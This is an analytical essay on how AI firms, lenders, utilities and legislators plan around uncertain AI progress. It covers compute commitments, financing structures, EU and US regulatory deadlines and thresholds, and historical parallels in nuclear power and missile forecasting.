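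Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on computing power. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customer contracts guaranteed Anthropic only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift part of the risk to them. It also relies heavily on two customers that supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report described by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

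Anthropic leases chips for about five years, but some of its power agreements run for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A company that signs a five-year contract has to guess what AI will be worth around 2031, and a 20-year contract extends that guess to the mid-2040s, by which time many forecasters expect AGI to have arrived.

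### OpenAI's revenue falls behind its plans

OpenAI now has the opposite problem. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). These figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates them.

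OpenAI's compute bills are also hard to establish because it has made no public filing of its own. A tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total uses face values and maximum amounts, so OpenAI may end up paying less. It is nearly 15 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, while the tracker's total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is about 10 times Anthropic's. The real payment timetable is not public, but if OpenAI's contracts were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $73 billion a year, nearly 50% more than its current annualised revenue.

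Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and a source who puts its reserves at $130 billion. At that rate the money would last just under three years. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round despite lowering its target. It points out that annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising is growing quickly, so two flat months do not mean it cannot pay.

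OpenAI released its 722 mathematical results during those same two months. Its most capable systems had improved dramatically while its revenue had not grown, which is good evidence for Amodei's distinction between capability and revenue. Revenue stalled less because AI adoption was slow than because some early users disliked GPT-6.2, Google's new model was attracting customers, and Anthropic had won many business customers. A company can correctly forecast both AI progress and total demand for AI, and still order too much compute because it misjudged its own market share.

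### How much Anthropic has really promised

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from under $300 billion to more than $900 billion. They come from successive versions of its filing and count different things. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up the seven main contracts in the October version. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud services alone and up to $750 billion including chip leases. The most recent total is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

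| Version of the filing | Total | What it covers | How much is hard to escape | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | $518 billion | Six partners | About 80% | Dina |
| October | $630 billion | Seven contracts | 70%, or $441 billion | Tully |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases | All but $213.8 billion | EconoTimes |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases | No new figure | EconoTimes |

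Some of the increase comes from new commitments, as the minimum payments to Google and Microsoft rose by almost $24 billion between the September draft and the November filing. Most of the increase comes from a broader count that includes leases that have not started and agreements signed after September.

Anthropic appears bound to pay at least $441 billion, and perhaps around $680 billion, as long as its suppliers deliver. The lower figure covers only the contracts marked as non-cancellable among the main seven. The higher figure covers all contracts with neither a right to terminate nor an unmet condition, which come to $681.6 billion, or 76% of the total. The other $213.8 billion, shown in the third row, is in contracts that have such a right or condition. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that the conditions include suppliers finding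 finance, securing sites and obtaining permits. If a supplier meets them, Anthropic may have to pay for those contracts too.

These totals exclude another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. They also don't measure what the company would lose if its forecast were wrong. If demand fell, it could still use some of the compute for research, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers and lenders would bear much of the loss.

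### Who else pays if the forecast is wrong

Anthropic could promise so much because other companies buy most of the equipment. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Epoch AI traced how investors financed one Anthropic project, which uses more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips.

A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. The lenders fall into three groups:

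| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without Broadcom's support |

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover up to $29 billion if Anthropic's payments and the resale of the chips fall short. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders, partly because they lack this guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. On $4.5 billion, that is about $124 million a year.

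The buildings have similar backing. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites for Fluidstack, which rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

These arrangements reduce the damage from some errors. Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they would lose less if the project failed early, and they hold the chips as security. But the guarantee may be needed when the chips are worth least. If AI demand collapsed, many companies would try to sell chips at once, and newer chips would already have reduced the value of old ones. Google would then be exposed as a cloud supplier expecting at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, as the designer of the chips and as a guarantor of the rent.

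Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of AI compute soon. Investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for leading AI companies by 2028. Lenders will therefore bet on AI companies' forecasts, at least with a guarantor, but the forecasts may still be wrong. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before OpenAI's growth stalled. On the day the stall was reported, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, fell by 12%. Nvidia's fell by 8%, although investors were also reacting to its chief executive's difficult Senate hearing.

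Lenders normally protect themselves by lending to many borrowers whose risks are unrelated. That is difficult here because OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in contracts that AIStockWire counts. If advanced AI took much longer than expected to earn money, both companies could fall short on their payments at the same time.

### Electricity grids for data centres that may never open

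Electricity companies make a similar bet with their customers' money. A utility may need years to build the lines and substations for a large data centre, and it usually recovers the cost through the bills of everyone it serves. If the data centre never opens, households and other businesses can be left paying for them. In the 1970s, utilities overestimated demand and ordered more power stations than they needed.

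In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about double their 2025 use, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and it does not expect developers to build them all.

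Amodei's figures imply much faster growth. He told Patel that the AI industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At full power all year, 300 gigawatts would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours, more than two and a half times what the agency projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. At 60% of full power, it would still use almost 1,600. Amodei was calculating in his head, and the agency's projection reflects governments' existing policies and delays in connecting to the grid. Still, a planner who built for one of these forecasts would have far too much or far too little computing power if the other proved correct.

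Developers' own requests are a poor guide, because a developer may ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever it gets power first. Extra requests cost little compared with the large sums a developer could lose without a connection.

Some regulators have responded with a version of take-or-pay. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on equipment for data centres that reserved 1,000 megawatts but use only 400. If the data centres pay in proportion to their use, they contribute $40 million and other customers cover the other $60 million. If they must pay for at least 85% of what they reserved, they contribute $85 million and other customers cover $15 million.

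Ohio's utilities commission approved a rule of this kind for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. They must also show that they can afford it, and they pay a fee if they cancel. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped requests may have been duplicates, and some projects may have moved to states with easier terms, so the fall does not show how much of the demand was real. But AEP Ohio no longer had to plan for about 17 gigawatts that nobody would pay to reserve, and it did not have to forecast the progress of AI to find this out.

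A minimum payment protects other customers only while the data centre's owner can pay it. If a large AI company failed, the owners of its chips, the owners of its buildings and the utility could all lose money in the same month. Regulators can ask for a deposit or a guarantee from a financially stronger company, as Anthropic's lenders did, but they cannot easily secure one for the full life of the power lines. The lines often last 40 years or more, while Ohio's contracts end after 12.

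## Can a law be written for an unknown date?

Ohio's regulators only had to decide who pays for unused power lines. Legislators who want to regulate AI itself must decide when duties begin and which models they cover. Both choices can go wrong if AI improves faster or slower than they expected. Legislators have six main devices for dealing with this problem:

| Device | What legislators assume about the pace of AI | How it fails |
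|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date | Regulators and companies will be ready by then, and the worst harm will not come sooner | The date arrives before the standards do, or the harm arrives before the date |
| Numerical threshold | The number will go on separating dangerous models from others | Cheaper methods put dangerous models below the line, and bigger budgets put ordinary ones above it |
| Trigger based on ability | Someone can measure the ability early enough to respond | People dispute the test, or only the developer knows the result |
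| Delegated power to amend | A regulator can keep up with AI better than a legislature can | The regulator does not use the power |
| Scheduled review | Nothing decisive will happen between reviews | AI changes faster than the calendar allows |
| Expiry date | Legislators will know more when the rule lapses, and will agree on what should replace it | A rule lapses while people still need it, or binds them long after they have changed their minds |

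The European Union has tried nearly all of these devices in one law and has already had to change some of its dates.

### The EU's staged dates

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, legislators changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

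| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

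The postponement did not affect the rules most relevant to transformative AI. Developers of the most capable models have had duties since 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them since August 2026. The delay most harms people whom AI systems already assess, such as job applicants.

A later start also exempts more systems. A company that sells a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies an incentive to launch before December 2027. The exemption may not last long for AI that developers update often, but it could last for years in a product that rarely changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

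### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The European Union gives two reasons for the amendment in its recitals, the paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies.

The standards matter because the duties are broad. For instance, a developer must make a high-risk system suitably accurate and robust, and a standard turns that duty into specific tests. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission still had none to adopt in 2026. Supervision was also uneven across countries. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says national authorities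 gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authority.

Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a shorter delay four months later. The Omnibus also makes changes that late standards do not explain, such as simplifying paperwork for smaller companies and moving AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into separate machinery law. The Commission could have published its own specifications and guidance instead of postponing, but according to the recitals these were late as well.

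The unfinished standards were a real obstacle, and lobbying probably influenced how legislators responded to it. Changes in forecasts of AI progress seem to have played no part. None of the 47 recitals mentions when AI might reach a particular level of ability. Some prominent forecasts also moved earlier while the Omnibus was going through Parliament, which would have been a reason to hurry.

### A trigger that legislators rejected

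The Commission originally wanted a trigger instead of new fixed dates. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for high-risk uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and those for products twelve months after. If nothing was ready, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

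Parliament preferred fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45. The final law uses the dates that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible start. If the standards had been ready in January 2027, the trigger would have started the duties for high-risk uses in July, five months before the date now in the law.

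However, a trigger helps companies only if the notice period is at least as long as their lead time. A company that needs a year to make its system comply cannot wait for an announcement that gives it six months' notice. It has to start before the announcement, without the standards, or miss the deadline.

Fixed dates were not very predictable in this case either. EU governments gave the law their final approval on 29 June 2026, the EU published it on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). Just over a week before the 2 August deadline, companies learned officially that it had moved.

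This could affect how they treat the next deadline. Suppose preparing early costs a company 10, preparing in a rush costs 16, and waiting costs nothing for now if legislators postpone the duty again. If the probability of postponement is *p*, waiting costs 16 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than 10 when p exceeds 37.5%. Companies that once put the chance of a delay at 10% would have prepared early. If the Omnibus raised their estimate to 40%, they will now wait, and many will be unready in December 2027, which would give legislators a reason to postpone again.

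### Why a compute threshold ages

The EU uses the amount of computation used in training to identify the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This measure is useful partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

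The number ages in two directions. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, while the largest training runs grow at least fourfold. If 10²⁵ was right in mid-2024, then after *t* years

- the threshold that covers the same ability is 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ
- the threshold that covers the same share of the largest training run is 10²⁵ × 4ᵗ.

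| Aim of the threshold | Mid-2024 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover models with the same ability | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Cover models equally close to the largest | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

After two years the thresholds differ by a factor of 144, and after four years by more than 20,000. METR's October findings suggest that methods at Anthropic may now be improving at least twice as fast. If that held across the industry from mid-2026, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nine each year instead of three, and the top right-hand figure would be about 1.4 × 10²².

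Growing budgets, by contrast, bring more developers under the law. A developer whose largest training run in mid-2024 was a twentieth of the threshold would cross it in about 26 months if its runs grew fourfold a year, even if its rivals' runs grew just as fast. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

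Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger it has in mind. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear, so a threshold for that danger should fall as methods improve, unless society's defences improve too. A threshold meant to catch new and poorly understood abilities should rise with the largest models, so no single number can serve both purposes for long. The EU defines the abilities that concern it by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising its threshold.

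Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret.

Training compute also measures only part of what makes a model capable. Xavier warns that a rule based only on training scale is likely to be incomplete, because developers have recently improved models a lot by refining them after the main training run and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. The EU's threshold does not count the computation used in answering.

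### Who can change the number

The Commission can amend the threshold through a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts on its own under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament and the EU's governments then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. Over six months, at the older rates, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.7 and the largest training run doubles. That much change is tolerable if the Commission updates the threshold every year or so. The Omnibus became law just over eight months after the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed it, even with a fixed deadline.

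The procedure is therefore fast enough for ordinary progress. Getting the Commission to use it is harder, because raising the threshold frees some developers from their duties and lowering it brings in others, who will object. The Act reduces this problem by treating the threshold as a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of what the model can do. This second power is a trigger based on ability, but the Commission can use it only after learning of the ability, often after the model's release.

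Under the Act, the Commission also considers each year whether to change the list of banned practices or high-risk uses, and it must evaluate the whole law by August 2029. An annual review can deal with harms that people can already see. Parliament's position of March 2026 included a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect about nine months later, on 2 December. The 2029 evaluation is of little use against a sudden acceleration, because several forecasters expect AI to be able to automate AI research before then.

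### California's annual recommendations

California, New York and Illinois have laws for the most advanced AI that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

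Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because developers write their own frameworks, the law can stay the same while safety methods change. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, SB 53 requires it to explain the change but does not prevent it.

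The law's definitions will become outdated, as will the EU's threshold. The revenue test could also miss a small company with efficient methods, which might build a dangerous model long before it earned $500 million. California's technology department must therefore recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's regulator can change its threshold on its own, but has no fixed date by which it must reconsider it. A law that set regular review dates and let a regulator make the changes would improve on both.

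### Three proposals in Congress

The US Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the models | Main control |
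|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force in California | The developer, under its own framework | Disclosure and fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, power to block models and limits on the pace of development |

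One stated motive is that AI has progressed faster than expected. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed it would". The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also expect more surprises. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

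None of the three would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier in the year. In June, members of both parties published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was still meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, the revised bill left stronger state laws in place.

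If Congress had enacted the June draft immediately, states would have been barred from acting until mid-2029, even though leading members of Congress changed their position within six months. Three years is long compared with how quickly AI and opinion about it changed in 2026, even if it sounds short for a law.

With an expiry date, it also matters what happens if legislators do nothing. Under the June draft, the states would have regained their power. In the EU, the Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts for five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the member governments object. Legislators who expect to be deadlocked when a rule's term ends should make their preferred outcome the default. Renewal is usually the better default for a safety duty, while expiry is better suited to a restriction that may prove unnecessary.

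### Eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this the proposal's biggest problem. Preparation alone would use up a year and a half of any warning time.

Suppose Congress treats METR's October report on Anthropic as the first sign and passes the law eight months later, in June 2027. The EU needed about as long to change its dates. That would be quick for Congress, since the current one ends in early January and the sponsors would have to start again in the next. Most of the law's measures would begin in December 2028, 26 months after the sign. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by then at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

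A shorter period would not necessarily help. The EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and its main high-risk duties, and began work on the standards even earlier, but the standards were still not ready in time. American regulators would face a similar task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Eighteen months may therefore be too long to wait given the danger, but still not enough time to develop the standards.

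The sponsors have a partial answer, because the Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models by emergency order would take effect almost immediately. Jacobs describes it as a power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". To use it well, the Secretary has to know about the danger, and the evaluators best placed to notice it would probably not be inside the companies for another 18 months. Congress could fix much of this by giving evaluators access first. They can observe a company and read its internal test results before anyone has agreed on a safety standard, so their access could begin within weeks, and duties that depend on finished standards could begin later.

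### Limiting the pace itself

The SAFE AI Act also contains a power that depends less on forecasts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

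Legislators would use this device to try to delay the date, whereas they use the others to prepare for whatever date arrives. If CAISI halved the pace, an ability that was two years away would be four years away, and regulators would have two more years to finish the standards. They would not need to know beforehand whether the ability was originally two years away or five.

The limit would be hard to set. At the rates used above, compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, which together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. If CAISI held the growth in training compute to twofold, the combined increase would still be sixfold. Measured in doublings, AI would advance at about 72% of its earlier pace. If AI-assisted research raised the improvement in methods to ninefold a year, the combined increase would be 18-fold, faster than before the limit. CAISI would also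 have to restrict the compute that companies use for experiments, because companies find better methods by running them.

A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but capability tests soon go out of date and companies could hold their models' scores down. Its sponsors would also have to answer the objection that foreign rivals, which the law would not bind, would catch up. Still, it is the only one of the three proposals that deals directly with the speed of development, the most likely reason for the deadlines in all three to fail.

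### The White House's short deadlines

Voluntary commitments can start much sooner. On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies in its 29 September accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

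The first deadline falls 93 days after the accord, about a sixth of the SAFE AI Act's 18 months. Such a short commitment hardly depends on AI timelines, because AI is unlikely to change enough in three months to end demand for auditors. If the terms prove wrong, the companies and the White House can revise them in the spring.

Moving quickly causes problems here too, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors will begin without an agreed list of what to check. The same order of events forced the EU to postpone, though it does less damage when the only duty is to hire someone. The larger weakness is that a company can leave a voluntary accord, so its rivals' conduct may matter more than the text, as it did for the companies' own safety frameworks.

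The accord could help prepare for the SAFE AI Act. If the auditors start work in January, they will have almost two years of experience by the time the act's main duties could begin, and Congress could base the legal standards on what the auditors found workable.

### Legal certainty and the freedom to amend

Companies want stable rules because complying means hiring staff, redesigning products and sometimes paying outside assessors. They will put this off if they think the rules may change. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies in which uncertainty about AI rules made companies hesitate to invest and left them unevenly prepared. But the researchers argue that regulators cannot remove all the uncertainty in advance and, within limits, should not try to.

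Their argument rests on a cycle of *regulatory learning*, in which a regulator improves its rules by seeing how people apply them. It has three stages:

1. The law puts pressure on developers to satisfy a broad requirement, such as robustness.
2. Developers try different ways of testing for it, and discuss the results with assessors, standards bodies and supervisors.
3. Those bodies collect what works and pass it to the Commission, which can then adjust the rules.

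Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn against settling the rules too early, because if the Commission fixed a detailed test before the second stage, it might lock in a bad one. They place particular hope in *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company tries out a system under a supervisor's guidance before it goes on general sale. The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to set up its own sandbox for some systems, alongside the national ones.

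The argument is conceptual and does not show how fast the cycle runs, which matters a great deal if AI changes faster than the Commission learns. The cycle starts with pressure from a binding duty, so by postponing the duty until December 2027, the EU may postpone much of the evidence that would have improved it. This drawback does not appear in the recitals. Sandboxes can replace some of that evidence, but the companies that volunteer for them may not be typical.

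Legislators can preserve some certainty by deciding in advance which parts of a law may change. They could write into the statute who has duties, what the duties are for and how much notice companies get of any change. A regulator could then adjust the compute threshold and the required tests on a fixed schedule. A company would know when the regulator will set the 2029 threshold and how long it will have to comply, even though it would not yet know the threshold itself.

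The right balance also differs between organizations. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may use it for ten years and has few lawyers to follow amendments, so it benefits greatly from a stable rule, and the harm from a faulty diagnosis depends little on AI timelines. The few frontier developers release new models every few months, employ large policy teams and already revise their own safety frameworks more often than most legislatures amend a law. They can cope with a threshold that changes every year, and their models are the ones for which an outdated threshold would be most dangerous.

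## What earlier technologies show about planning under uncertainty

Governments and companies have often had to plan for a technology before they knew how fast it would develop or how much harm it would do. Planning for American power stations in the 1970s and for the missile build-up of the 1960s led to far more of both than anyone needed. Scientists who paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and governments that limited ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987 did better, because they changed their rules as they learned more. Computer chip makers had an easier problem, because their technology improved for decades at a rate they could roughly predict.

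### Power stations for demand that never came

Until 1973, US electricity use grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it every decade. A nuclear power station took eight to ten years to plan and build, so utilities had to order each one for the demand they expected a decade later. Growth then fell by more than half as the economy slowed and customers responded to higher bills. Utilities eventually cancelled about half of the reactors they had ordered, including all those ordered between 1974 and 1978.

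The best-known failure was in the Pacific Northwest, where utilities expected demand to grow by nearly 5% a year far into the future. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, some utilities hired consultants to make their forecasts and others guessed. Many small ones used forecasts from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams. A trade group then combined the utilities' forecasts and reported the results to Bonneville. Many of the more than one hundred forecasts in the total were therefore Bonneville's own, although they appeared to be independent.

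Small errors in a growth rate matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to build. Over ten years, demand rises by 61% at 4.9% a year and by 47% at 3.9%, so the lower rate reduces the new supply the region needs by almost a quarter. The trade group lowered its growth forecast by one percentage point in about 1976. According to Financial History, the group's forecast of average demand in 1981–82 fell from 19,199 megawatts in 1974 to 17,789 in 1977, a reduction larger than the full output of one new reactor.

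In July 1976, 88 utilities signed contracts for two more reactors that the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) planned to build. WPPSS had agreed to the project in 1974 and expected to finish the reactors in 1982 and 1984 at a total cost of $2.4 billion. The contracts were take-or-pay, like Anthropic's contracts for computing power, so the utilities promised to pay even if the reactors never produced electricity. One month later, WPPSS raised its estimate by $540 million. By 1981 the estimate was $9.8 billion, and 45 cents of every dollar WPPSS borrowed went to interest.

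WPPSS abandoned both reactors in January 1982. In June 1983, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts, and in August WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. With interest, repayment would have cost about $7.2 billion, according to an opinion by Justice Brachtenbach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (1988) described it as the largest default on publicly issued securities in the history of American securities markets.

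WPPSS had started five reactors in all and finished one. Bonneville's customers will keep paying for two of the unfinished ones until 2044, and in 2020 they paid $87 million. Poor forecasts were only part of the trouble. Engineers were still designing the reactors during construction, which led to expensive changes, and interest rates reached record levels. But a better forecast could have kept a utility out of the last two reactors, as one did in Seattle.

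Seattle had the chance to take a 10% share. To settle a lawsuit by an environmental group, the city commissioned its own study of demand, *Energy 1990*. The study assumed that customers would use less electricity as it became more expensive, an effect the region's utilities had largely ignored. It found that saving energy could replace much of the new supply. The city council voted against taking the share in the same month that the 88 utilities signed. Saving energy takes less time than building a reactor, and the city could expand it a little each year, so Seattle no longer had to know what demand would be in 1984.

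Spending affects demand differently in AI than it did in electricity. Bonneville's rates rose more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983, largely to pay for the reactors, and the higher rates gave customers a reason to use less electricity. By contrast, an AI company that buys more computing power can build better models, which may attract more customers. Spending based on an optimistic forecast of AI demand can therefore help create that demand, although OpenAI's recent sales show that a company cannot rely on this.

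### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs it would have several years later, although their U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecasts of February 1960 with what later analysis showed:

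| Date | Actual number of Soviet launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably inferred that it would deploy many of them. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model, because the SS-6 was cumbersome and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

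At first, further study made the disagreement worse. In August 1960, forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers (Army and Navy) to 700 (Air Force), and the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes. Nobody had found an operational launch site outside the test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and the other agencies could not prove it wrong because so much of the country had not been photographed. Parkinson and Potter note that the footnotes tended to support each service's short-term interests.

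The argument over the missile gap ended when the United States could count Soviet launchers. A satellite returned the first usable photographs in August 1960, and later missions showed ICBM sites under construction. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the gap was a hoax. That September, the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of the current Soviet total to 10–25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They forecast 75–125 for mid-1963, while the Air Force still expected about 250. The actual figure was 91. Forecasting two years ahead had become much easier because a site took roughly 18 months or more to prepare, so work on many of the 1963 launchers would soon be visible.

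President Kennedy had warned of a missile gap with the Soviet Union and said that in an uncertain age he wanted to "err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Early in 1961 he tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he discovered after only three or four weeks in office that the United States was ahead.

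Even so, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed later that year to have 1,887 long-range missiles by 1967, compared with the 3,569 that the Air Force and Navy wanted. McNamara called the future Soviet total "intrinsically uncertain", since Soviet leaders might not have decided on it yet and would take American decisions into account. As a hedge, he expanded Minuteman production so that the United States could have extra missiles ready about 26 months after ordering them.

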